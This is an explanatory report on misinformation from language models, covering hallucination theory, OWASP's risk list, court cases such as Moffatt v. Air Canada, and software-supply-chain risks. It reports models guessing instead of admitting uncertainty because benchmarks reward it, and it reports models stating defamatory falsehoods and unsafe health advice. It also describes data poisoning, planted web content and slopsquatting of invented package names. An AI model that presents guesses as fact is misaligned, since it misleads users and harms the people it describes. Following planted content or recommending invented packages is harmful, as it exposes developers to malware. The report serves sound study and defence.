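# Misinformation from language models: how it causes harm and how often incident records show it

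## What misinformation from a language model is

Lambros and Wilson (2026) found in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* that misinformation ranks second by recorded incidents among 20 candidate security risks of software built on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Security practitioners who voted on the same risks ranked it 13th.

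The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation whose ranked lists of risks help developers and security teams decide what to guard against first. Lambros and Wilson, who help run the list for language models, warn that the gap between the two rankings measures disagreement, not how far anyone underrates the risk. How to interpret the gap depends largely on what the voters and the record-keepers each counted as misinformation.

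Misinformation from a language model is output that is false, unsupported or misleading, and credible enough to influence a person, an automated workflow or a software agent. (An agent is a program in which a model's output triggers actions, such as sending an email or issuing a refund.) If a model answers a question about tax law with gibberish, it has failed, but the answer isn't misinformation because nobody will rely on it to file a return.

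Unlike ordinary usage, this definition doesn't depend on intent. *Misinformation, hallucinations and GenAI*, a New Zealand government guide for public agencies, follows ordinary usage. It defines disinformation as false or altered information that someone knowingly shares to cause harm or serve a wider aim, and misinformation as false or misleading information that nobody made or shared with the direct intention of causing harm. This test works better for people than for software, because a chatbot that gives out the wrong refund policy has no motive to examine. If an attacker planted the error, the company and the customer may both be unaware of it.

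Disinformation has its usual meaning here, which is false content that somebody makes or spreads on purpose to deceive, with or without the help of AI. A political operative who has a model write a false story about a candidate, and then posts it, is spreading disinformation. One event can involve both disinformation and misinformation from a model. OWASP's 2023 entry *LLM09* describes a news organisation that relies heavily on a model to write its articles and an attacker who feeds that model misleading material. The attacker is running a disinformation campaign, and as a result the editors receive misinformation from their own model.

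A hallucination is content that a model makes up and presents as fact. In a well-known example, ChatGPT supplied court cases that did not exist. Overreliance is acting on model output without the checking that the stakes call for, as when a lawyer puts such cases into a brief without looking them up. It is a fault in how people or systems use an answer, so it can occur even when the answer is right.

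Many writers use "hallucination" for any false statement by a model. The term is more useful if it covers only made-up content, because a model can also mislead people without making anything up. OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* mentions chatbots that presented settled medical questions as open, which led users to think unsupported treatments were still under debate. Every sentence in such an answer could be true, since some people do recommend the treatment. The Center for Internet Security's *The LLM Misinformation Problem I Was Not Expecting* reports a milder case from teaching, in which some model answers described LDAP, a protocol for looking up entries in a directory, as a type of authentication. LDAP does play a part in checking passwords, so the answer is close enough to the truth to convince students, but it leaves them confused.

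An answer can also be wrong because it is out of date. A model that finished training in the spring may still repeat a company's spring refund policy in the autumn, after the policy has changed, unless the software around the model looks up the current one.

A model may also reproduce falsehoods from a bad source rather than invent them. The list that OWASP (2023) published in October describes a competitor who plants inaccurate documents in a model's training data, after which the falsehoods appear in answers to consumers. SecureFlag's *Misinformation Vulnerability in LLM*, a page from a security training company, separates cause from result in such cases. It calls the attack data poisoning, or prompt injection if the attacker uses text that the model reads while in use, and it calls the false output that then drives a decision misinformation.

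### Why models state falsehoods

Hallucination remains a major cause of misinformation, and its origin is fairly well understood. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), of OpenAI and Georgia Tech, trace it to the two stages of model training.

In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns from a vast amount of text which strings of words are likely. Likely statements are often true. Einstein's birthday appears in the training text many times, always with the same date, and large models seldom get it wrong. Errors are more likely with facts that follow no pattern and come up rarely. Kalai and colleagues asked an open-source model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's own birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. The model had learned what form the answer should take but not the date itself, and in three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January.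 The correct date is in the autumn.

The paper turns this into a mathematical bound by way of a simpler task. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid and half of them random errors, and sort them. Any language model can do the sorting: accept a statement if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and reject it otherwise. If the model sorts a fraction err_iiv of the pile wrongly, then the rate err at which it generates errors satisfies

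err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures one kind of miscalibration, a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in its training text. The middle term is tiny for birthdays, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero. That leaves the first term, so a model that cannot distinguish true birthdays from false ones will state false ones.

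To estimate how many facts fall into that class, Kalai and colleagues use Alan Turing's idea that the fraction of items appearing exactly once in a sample is a good guide to how much the sample has missed. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound is slightly lower because it subtracts δ, 2/364, and a term that shrinks as the training set grows. With a billion training examples, the last two are about half a percentage point each.

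All of this assumes that the training text has no errors, but real training text has many, and models copy some of them. Some models are also bad at particular tasks. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, which has one. Language models process text in chunks of several letters, which makes letters hard to count, though DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spells the word out first and counts them reliably.

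Developers could correct much of this in the second stage, post-training, when they tune the model to be helpful and truthful. For instance, they could train it to say "I don't know". But most of the tests developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right scores a tenth of a point on average if it guesses and zero if it abstains, so guessing is always the better strategy. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at best.

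They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, the deduction is nine points. A model that is 80% sure would lose one point on average by answering, so it does better to abstain.

The account of pretraining has stronger support than the account of post-training because it rests on a theorem. The account of post-training is an argument from incentives, and a survey of ten benchmarks can show what the tests reward but not how much that reward changed any particular model. The theorem applies only to models that match the statistics of their training text, so it does not make hallucination inevitable in finished products. It would not cover a program that answered from a fixed database and otherwise said "I don't know", though such a program would answer very little.

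### How the OWASP entry changed

A false answer causes harm only when a person or program acts on it. OWASP has described that step differently in each edition of its list.

OWASP's top 10 for language model applications began in the spring of 2023 with Steve Wilson, who was researching the security of language models. According to his account in O'Reilly's *Chapter 2. The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, he gave ChatGPT some examples from OWASP's existing top 10 for web applications, asked for a similar draft on language models, and sent the result to one of OWASP's founders. Nearly 500 experts then joined the project. They wrote up 43 threats and cut them to ten through several rounds of voting.

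Number 9 on that first list was Overreliance. OWASP summarised this risk of large language models (LLMs) as "systems or people overly depending on LLMs without oversight", which places the fault in the dependence. OWASP separated it from insecure output handling, in which a program passes a model's output to other software without proper checks and the output does damage there, for example by running as code. Whether the output is true is central to overreliance but hardly matters for insecure output handling.

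The 2025 edition kept the entry at number 9 but renamed it Misinformation, shifting the focus from the reader's mistake to the faulty output. OWASP defined the risk as false or misleading information that appears credible. It named hallucination as a major cause and listed biased training data and incomplete information as others. It reduced overreliance to "a related issue", in which users trust the output too much and fail to verify it. The 2025 passage on overreliance mentioned only users, whereas the 2023 entry had covered systems as well as people that rely on a model.

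In August 2026 the misinformation entry in the OWASP LLM Top 10 rose to number 7. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the new definition covers output that is wrong, incomplete, misleading or unsupported, and believable enough to sway a person's decision, an automated workflow or an agent's action. It includes systems as well as people, as the 2023 definition did, but describes the systems in more detail. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a review by the security vendor Invicti, quotes the new edition's reasoning that "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action" once people or programs act on a model's output.

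When a language model works as an agent, its false statements can cause harm without anyone reading them. Suppose a customer tells an AI customer-service agent that a parcel never arrived, although it did. The model restates this as a fact about the order, and the next step in the software pays a refund. No employee has read the false statement, so the harm does not come from an employee trusting it too much. SecureFlag describes this as typical of agents. The system holds an incorrect belief about the current state of some resource, meaning a statement that does not match the facts, and a later step uses it. Checking the delivery record before payment would prevent the mistaken refund, whereas warning users to double-check answers would not.

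In the press release from OWASP (2026), Wilson linked the wider scope to AI's shift from models that generate content to agents that can act on their own. That shift is a good reason to widen the definition, but it complicates comparisons over time, since a broader category takes in more events even if nothing in the world has changed. The entry's rise from ninth to seventh also may not mean that practitioners became more worried, because the 2026 edition was the first to weigh the vote against recorded incidents.

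### Incidents, hazards and ways of counting them

Most false answers never become incidents in any official sense. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, proposed standard terms in OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), after more than 18 months of expert discussion. An AI incident, as OECD's *Name it to tame it* sets out the definition, is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these harms:

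- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm but has not yet done so. When a chatbot recommends ten times the safe dose of a drug, the event is an incident if a patient takes that dose and falls ill, but a hazard if a pharmacist notices the error first, even though the chatbot's answer is the same.

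Some losses don't fit the list neatly. A traveller who loses money because a chatbot misstated the refund rules has suffered harm to property only if we read that term broadly. The people who run incident databases have to decide such cases themselves, and they differ on whether to include near harms and on what counts as a single event.

Once the records exist, there are several ways to express how common misinformation is. The count is the number of misinformation records. The share is that number as a fraction of all the records in the collection. The rate is the number of records divided by the number of uses in which misinformation could have done harm. An invented example shows how they can come apart:

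| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in which a false answer could do harm | 10 million | 40 million |
| Misinformation records (count) | 100 | 200 |
| All records in the collection | 400 | 500 |
| Share | 25% | 40% |
| Rate per million uses | 10 | 5 |

The count doubles and the share rises from a quarter to two fifths, but each use of the model is half as likely as before to end in a recorded incident. A newspaper and the developer could both be truthful if one reported a surge in AI misinformation and the other a safer product. An incident database can supply the count and the share, but calculating the rate also requires a figure for total use, which has to come from elsewhere, usually the companies that run the models.

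## How false answers harm people who act on them

A false answer can cause harm when a reader believes it and does something they would not otherwise have done. If they lose money or damage their health as a result, a dispute often follows over who is responsible. At each step, somebody could still prevent or limit the harm. Early on it is usually the company that runs the software, and later it is more often the reader.

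### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims dispute from British Columbia, documents one small case from beginning to end. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. The same day, while booking a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website, Moffatt asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that the airline offered them, and that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduction "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". But Air Canada did not accept claims after travel.

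The airline could have prevented the harm at this first link by checking the chatbot's answers against its own policy. For software built on language models, OWASP recommends retrieval-augmented generation, in which the program looks up trusted documents and gives them to the model to use in its answer. This helps only if the model follows those documents. Air Canada's chatbot gave a false answer that linked to the airline's own web page with the correct policy.

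The answer probably seemed more credible because the link looked like a source, and because it appeared on the airline's own site, gave an exact deadline and named the form to fill in. Showing the policy text beside the answer would have exposed the contradiction. A general warning that chatbots make mistakes would have helped less, because it applies equally to correct answers and so gives customers no reason to doubt a particular one.

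Moffatt relied on the answer without reading the linked page, and Air Canada later argued that the correct information was there. Moffatt did phone the airline that day to ask how large the discount would be, and a representative said that each flight would cost about C$380. Nothing in the evidence suggests that the representative mentioned when to apply. A question about this from either of them might have prevented the dispute.

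Moffatt then bought a ticket to Toronto for C$794.98 and, five days later, a return ticket for C$845.38. A notice on the payment page that bereavement fares require an application before travel would have reached Moffatt in time. Part of the loss may have been avoidable even after both purchases, because Moffatt applied for the reduction on 17 November, the day before the return flight. But Moffatt was still exchanging emails with the airline the following February, when a refund was the only remedy left. Air Canada offered a C$200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

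In the dispute that followed, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers reasoned that a chatbot is part of the company's website and that the company is responsible for everything on the site. Customers also had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. The airline also relied on the terms of its tariff, the contract that governs its fares, but never gave the tribunal a copy.

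Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline had made the statement carelessly, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. These requirements closely match the steps in the chain, and Moffatt had evidence for most of them, including a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

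The damages look C$20 too low. Rivers gave the total of the two fares as C$1,630.36 instead of C$1,640.36, and made another C$10 error in calculating the discounted fare to Toronto. Correcting both errors brings the damages to C$670.88.

OWASP uses the case as an example of misinformation from language models, but it is unclear whether Air Canada's chatbot used one. The airline did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, and Moffatt used it almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It may have returned text that an employee had written. The case is good evidence of how a false answer leads to a loss, but it does little to show that language models invent refund policies.

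### When the victim is not the one who believes it

Moffatt read the false answer and was also the person it harmed. When a model makes a false statement about someone, that person usually knows it is false but can be harmed if others believe it.

In August 2024 Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. ChatGPT answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to murder the third, and was serving 21 years in prison. Nobody had ever accused him of a crime. But Holmen does have three sons and comes from Trondheim, where ChatGPT set the story, and the age gap it gave between the two boys was roughly right. Those details would have made the story more convincing to anyone who knew him slightly.

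On 20 March 2025, noyb (2025), an Austrian group that campaigns for data protection, filed a complaint against OpenAI with Norway's data protection authority. According to the complaint, Holmen had already contacted OpenAI and received only a template reply. noyb based the complaint on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law that also applies in Norway and requires companies to keep personal data accurate and take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors. It asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the output and adjust its model, to restrict OpenAI's use of Holmen's data in the meantime, and to consider a fine.

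A complaint of this kind doesn't depend on whether anyone believed the story, and noyb named nobody besides Holmen who had seen it. The group described him as deeply troubled and wrote that the output could harm his private life if it spread in his community. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *ChatGPT Generates Defamatory Falsehoods Leading to GDPR Violations* (2025), classed the event as an incident on the ground that the output had directly harmed his reputation. His distress is well documented, but damage to his reputation is not.

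Another user might not have got the same answer. The BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* reports that, according to noyb, Holmen had made several searches that day, including one for his brother's name, and that these could have influenced the story about his children.

OpenAI has since let ChatGPT search the web when someone asks about a person. In *AI hallucinations* (2025), noyb accepts that ChatGPT has stopped calling Holmen a murderer, but objects that the false information may remain inside the model and that OpenAI does not answer requests to see what data it holds. In an earlier complaint about a public figure's date of birth, OpenAI said it could block information in response to certain prompts but could not correct it.

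Web search helps Holmen more than a disclaimer does because it changes the output itself. The disclaimer that ChatGPT can make mistakes depends on users heeding it, which the person described in the answer can't control.

noyb lists Holmen's case as still pending a year and eight months after filing, with no new entry since June 2025. The Irish Data Protection Commission is now in charge of it because, under EU rules, a company with a European base deals mainly with the regulator of that country, and OpenAI's base is in Dublin. noyb had tried to prevent the transfer to Ireland by arguing that the Dublin office made no real decisions about the model. The Cross-Border Data Forum suggests that the transfer may also have absorbed or frozen other investigations of ChatGPT.

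### Defamation suits in 2025 and 2026

Defamation law requires more of a plaintiff than the GDPR does. In general, the false statement must have reached someone other than the plaintiff, the company must have been at fault, and the plaintiff must have suffered harm, though courts presume harm for some serious accusations.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has unusually direct evidence of harm. Customers who cancelled their contracts told the company they had read on Google that it had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, but there was no such lawsuit. The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025) reports that Wolf River's executives then found the claim in the AI-written summary at the top of Google's search results and tried to correct it with Google's tools, without success. The summary cited sources, but according to the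 company they did not support the claim. Customers could have discovered the error by opening the sources, but Wolf River could not make them do so. The company sued in March 2025 and is seeking more than $100 million. In January 2026 a federal court returned the case to the Minnesota state courts, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

Other plaintiffs have struggled to show harm. In the first known case of this kind to be decided, a judge ruled for OpenAI against Mark Walters, a radio host, because there was too little evidence that his reputation was damaged or that the company was at fault. The Daily Record (2025) reported in November 2025 that no plaintiff had yet won. The following June, the law firm Benesch's *When ChatGPT Lies* (2026) still described the early suits as struggling, especially where the company had posted a disclaimer or the plaintiff could not prove harm.

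Two American plaintiffs have since got past the first stage of their lawsuits. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, dropped a suit against Meta in August 2025 after the two sides agreed to work together on reducing false content. That October he sued Google over 22 statements by its AI products, including that he had a criminal conviction for assault and had taken part in the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that Starbuck had not shown who received the statements. Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). Starbuck had described two people who approached him about claims from Google's AI, and one of them believed he had been at the Capitol.

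Starbuck also alleged that Google's AI had generated an admission that it gave false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that this figure came from the same software he accuses of routinely making things up. The objection to the number is strong, but Delaware courts accept a plaintiff's factual allegations at this stage and ask only whether the claim could conceivably succeed.

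The decision settles little about AI because Google assumed, for the purposes of its motion, that a model's output can be defamatory. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) notes that Adams left the novel questions for later. One of them is fault. A public figure in the United States must prove that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was false. A company that has never heard of an error can say it didn't know. Starbuck complained publicly to Google in December 2023 and February 2024, then wrote to its legal department twice in the summer of 2025, and all 22 statements came after those letters.

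James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, is suing Google, alleging that its AI summaries described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. A federal judge in Illinois let part of his case go ahead in September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that he filed a new version on 14 October, alleging that the false claims continued until at least late September, long after he began telling Google about them. No court has tested those allegations yet.

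On 12 June 2026 the Munich Regional Court went further, holding in a preliminary ruling that Google is directly responsible for what its AI summaries claim. The summaries had wrongly linked two Munich publishers to scams (University of Technology Sydney [UTS], 2026), and the court ordered Google to stop spreading the claims. According to the security association ASIS International, the judges reasoned that only Google could correct the software, and they did not accept a disclaimer as a defence. Rivers had reasoned similarly about Air Canada's website. Google has said it will appeal.

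### Health advice

Health advice from a language model can also harm people who act on it. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his table salt with sodium bromide, which he bought online and ate for three months. Bromide is poisonous in such quantities. He came to hospital convinced that a neighbour was poisoning him, began to hallucinate, and stayed for three weeks.

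The injury is well documented, but ChatGPT's role is less so because the doctors never saw the conversation. When they asked an older version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, so the answer the man received may have been correct for a use he did not have in mind. If ChatGPT had asked what he wanted the substitute for, or if he had mentioned his plan to a doctor or pharmacist, he would probably have kept using table salt.

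Acting on a false answer can also mean delaying medical care. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports on a lawsuit in California in which a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance. He says the advice led him to put off seeking care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. To win, he will have to show that he would otherwise have gone to a doctor sooner and that earlier treatment would have helped.

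Cases like these cannot show how often people make bad medical decisions with a chatbot's help, but an experiment can come closer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations, drawn from a set of ten. The participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, with options ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance. Bean and colleagues randomly assigned them to use either one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any source they liked.

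When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the people who used other sources.

Much of the models' medical knowledge did not reach users. Users left out important symptoms, and the models sometimes gave them good and bad suggestions together. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

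Nobody in the experiment was ill, so wrong choices injured no one. Real patients might try harder, ask a relative, or notice that they were getting worse. Developers have also replaced all three models with stronger ones. But greater medical knowledge will not by itself solve the problem, because these models already did far better alone than with a user. A model that asked about missing symptoms before answering might help more.

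### How organisations react

Once a case becomes public, the organisation responsible can try to repair the software, compensate the victim or deny that anything went wrong. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) examined which reactions reach the news. They used 9,705 entries, each with one news article, from three public collections: the AI Incident Database (AIID), the AIAAIC Repository, which covers incidents and controversies involving AI and automation, and the OECD's monitor (AIM). A language model, GPT-5-mini, listed the responses reported in each article and sorted them into 32 types, with up to five per entry.

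The model found no response in 2,803 entries, either because the article reported none or because it did not describe an AI incident. Another nine dropped out for technical reasons. Among the remaining 6,893, legal and regulatory action was especially common:

| Reported response | Share of entries, lowest to highest of the three collections |
|---|---|
| Action by courts, police or regulators | 33.5–44.6% |
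| Investigation of the incident | 30.1–42.8% |
| Restriction or withdrawal of the system | 19.5–25.2% |
| Compensation or other financial and market measures | 12.6–15.8% |
| Denial or avoidance | 3.3–4.4% |

These figures cover AI incidents of every kind, including facial recognition and deepfakes, so they do not show how organisations usually react to false answers. They also depend on what journalists report, and an engineer's correction to a model rarely makes the news, whereas a lawsuit is public. Popchanovska and colleagues think their figures understate denial for a similar reason, because a company that stays silent gives reporters little to write about.

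The sorting was reasonably consistent. In a sample of 300 entries, two human annotators agreed on about two thirds of the labels that either of them used, and GPT-5-mini agreed more closely with each annotator than they did with each other. But both the annotators and the model worked from the names of the 32 types, without definitions. An entry on Holmen is misleadingly labelled as a case in which somebody restricted the system, when the article describes Apple suspending a different product, a tool that summarised news.

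Popchanovska and colleagues also traced individual cases, several of which involved false output. Reactions to the output itself were mostly corrections, pauses and software changes. When the technology site CNET published AI-written articles with factual errors, it put a warning on the articles while it checked them and eventually corrected more than half. Its parent company paused the use of AI for articles. In Holmen's case, OpenAI added web search. Google promised more testing of its chatbot Bard after an advertisement showed it making a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope.

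Bard's error cost Google's parent company, Alphabet, far more than any of the court awards here. Alphabet's shares fell by up to 9% in a day, cutting its market value by about $100 billion. Investors presumably sold because they learned that the answer was wrong and thought less of Google's technology, not because they had relied on the answer themselves.

Fines and damages address a loss that has already happened, and they change future answers only if they lead someone to act differently. Court penalties for citing cases that an AI tool had invented gave lawyers a reason to check their citations but did not change the tools. The C$812 award against Air Canada gave the airline a small incentive to fix its chatbot.

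Popchanovska and colleagues did not test whether any of these responses worked, and they counted announced measures as well as completed ones. Air Canada told Moffatt in February 2023 that it had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, but the entries the researchers traced contain no report that it made the update.

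## How false answers become security failures

Air Canada's chatbot gave a false answer without being attacked, and the error cost one customer a few hundred dollars. A false answer can do more damage in software work, where the person or agent acting on it may have access to passwords, servers and customer data. It can let an intruder in, waste the time of people who fix security flaws, or lead an agent to destroy data. The evidence for these harms is uneven, ranging from demonstrations of what could happen to attempts on real targets and recorded losses.

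### Invented software packages

Programmers build on packages, bundles of code that other people publish in public registries. The main registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. One command fetches a package by name and can run its code immediately. If a coding assistant recommends a package that does not exist, the command normally fails and the programmer loses a minute.

Anyone with an email address can publish a package on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads. An attacker can ask a model many programming questions, note the package names it makes up, and publish malicious code under one of them. A programmer who later gets and follows that suggestion installs the attacker's code. Security researchers call this slopsquatting, after typosquatting, in which attackers register misspelt names of popular packages.

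*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), presented at USENIX Security in 2025, provides the standard measurement of how often models invent package names. The researchers gave 16 models two sets of programming tasks, one of popular Stack Overflow questions and one that another model wrote from descriptions of widely used packages. All 16 models wrote Python and 14 also wrote JavaScript, for a total of 576,000 code samples. The researchers collected package names from any install commands in the output. They also asked each model which packages its code needed and, separately, which packages the original task called for. They then compared the names with lists of all packages on the Python and JavaScript registries on 10 January 2024.

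The models generated 2.23 million package names, of which 440,445 (19.7%) did not exist. The average rate was 5.2% for the three commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the 13 freely available models, so the overall figure depends heavily on which models the researchers chose.

An attacker also needs to know which invented names will come up again. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. For 43% of the prompts, the same name came back in all ten runs, and for 39% it never came back. An attacker could therefore find the recurring names with little effort by repeating a few questions.

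The models in the study, such as GPT-4 and CodeLlama, date from 2023 and early 2024, and developers have since replaced them with much stronger ones. In August 2026, *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist* (Churchill, 2026) still presented the 19.7% figure as a fact about current AI.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) is a better guide to recent models. Churilov ran the same prompts in April 2026 on five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, which invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names they gave. DeepSeek's model, the only one of the five with freely available weights, invented 4.8%. Among leading models, the gap between open and commercial ones had therefore closed, but even the lowest rate was no better than GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59% two years earlier.

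That comparison is only approximate. Churilov took names from install commands and import statements in the code, whereas Spracklen and colleagues got most of theirs by asking the models. The prompts have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training. Small changes of method matter here. Churilov's earlier versions gave rates about a quarter higher, mainly because they counted some correct import statements as errors. (In Python, the name a programmer imports can differ from the name of the package that contains it.)

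Smaller models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that eight models, some of them very small, invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named. Retrieval-augmented generation cut that to 11.5%. The models Churilov tested answered from memory, so a coding agent that looks up packages before installing them might also do better than his figures suggest.

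In November 2026, Churilov checked 2,282 package names invented by the models against the registries and found that people had registered 25 of them in about six months. One had carried malware, which npm removed. Two were empty, and Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware, though there is no evidence that the attackers got those names from a model.

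Churilov had also accidentally published a list of 104 names that all five models invented, and it was online for the whole six months. Only one of the names was registered, with an empty package. This is mildly reassuring, but few people may have seen the list, and the study was large enough to detect only a large increase.

### Attacks and near misses

The clearest real case of an invented package name spreading caused no harm. In October 2025 somebody added 47 AI-written instruction files for coding agents to a public code repository. At least two contained an instruction to run a package called react-codeshift, which did not exist. The name combines those of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Other people copied the files, mostly by duplicating the whole repository, until 237 repositories contained the instruction.

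In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, describes registering the name with an empty package on 14 January 2026, before an attacker could. After an initial burst of downloads from automated scanners, the package was still downloaded one to four times a day. Eriksen attributes these later downloads to agents following the instructions, which is plausible but hard to confirm from download counts. In the OECD's terms, this was a hazard, not an incident. 張 (2026), in *幽靈依賴*, a Taiwanese article about such attacks, wrongly says that all 237 repositories automatically downloaded the package, when they had only mentioned it.

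Churchill gives a second-hand account of an incident at the software firm Softjourn that came closer to causing harm. A coding agent recommended a package whose name it had made up, and an attacker had already registered that name with malicious code. The firm requires a manual check of every package an AI recommends. The engineer saw that the package's repository was a few days old and had almost no downloads, and did not install the package.

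The PhantomRaven campaign stole data, but its connection to AI is uncertain. Koi Security's *PhantomRaven npm malware hidden in invisible dependencies* describes 126 npm packages that appeared from August 2025 and collected developers' passwords and access tokens. The packages themselves looked harmless, but they made npm fetch the malicious part from the attacker's server during installation, where most security scanners did not look. Koi Security counted more than 86,000 downloads, some of which came from scanners and registry mirrors. Eriksen estimates that a new package gets 60 to 100 such downloads on its first day, which comes to roughly 8,000 to 13,000 for 126 packages.

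Koi Security infers that the attacker chose names that AI assistants tend to invent. One of its examples is unused-imports, for which the real package is eslint-plugin-unused-imports. But ESLint, the tool this package extends, lets programmers leave out the eslint-plugin- prefix in its settings, so a person could easily make the same mistake without AI. Other names on the list, such as crowdstrike and airbnb-scraper, look more like attempts to borrow a company's reputation. Koi Security also writes that victims installed the packages on an AI's recommendation, but it shows no such recommendation.

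It is unclear whether PhantomRaven was a criminal attack. In March 2026, Misal and Raj reported 88 more packages in *The Return of PhantomRaven*, written for the security company Endor Labs. According to longform.social, Endor Labs later added that a known security researcher had allegedly produced them as an experiment. The software testing company testRigor reports that Endor Labs found no evidence of further use of the collected data. It adds that the packages were not labeled as research. The affected developers still had to treat their passwords as stolen.

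*Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated that models invent addresses for code repositories and add-ons for agents, as well as package names, and that an attacker could exploit those too. Researchers have shown convincingly that models invent predictable package names, and at least one package with such a name has carried malware. Evidence that this has led to a theft is much weaker.

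### False vulnerability reports

A model can also invent a security flaw in a real program. Many software projects invite the public to report vulnerabilities, and some pay for valid reports. Someone may ask a model to find a flaw, receive a convincing description of one that doesn't exist, and submit it. The project's maintainers then have to study the code to confirm that the flaw isn't there, which takes far longer than generating the report.

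The best-known case is curl, a free program for transferring data that runs in billions of devices. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote on his blog in July 2025 that about 20% of that year's security reports were "AI slop" and only about 5% described genuine vulnerabilities. Each report occupied three or four members of the seven-person security team, usually for half an hour or more. At the end of January 2026, the project stopped paying for reports to remove the incentive to send bad ones.

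The recorded loss here was working time, and no intruder gained access to anything. The risk to security is indirect, since a real flaw may wait longer for attention while the team disproves false reports. AI also seems to have been only part of the problem. In Stenberg's figures, about three quarters of submissions were neither obvious AI slop nor genuine vulnerabilities, though a model may have written some of these without it being obvious.

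AI tools have also helped curl. In autumn 2025 the researcher Joshua Rogers used them to compile a long list of possible bugs, which led to dozens of fixes. Maintainers lose much less time to false reports when the senders have tested their claims first. The bad reports therefore involve overreliance as well as misinformation. Unusually, the person who relies on the answer leaves most of the resulting work to somebody else.

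### Content planted for chatbots to repeat

An attacker can supply a falsehood instead of waiting for a model to invent one. *How to Manage Misinformation in Large Language Models* (Ferentinos, Tubiana and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this can happen. Web pages planted by the attacker may end up in the text that developers collect to train a model, or a chatbot may find them when it searches the web to answer a question.

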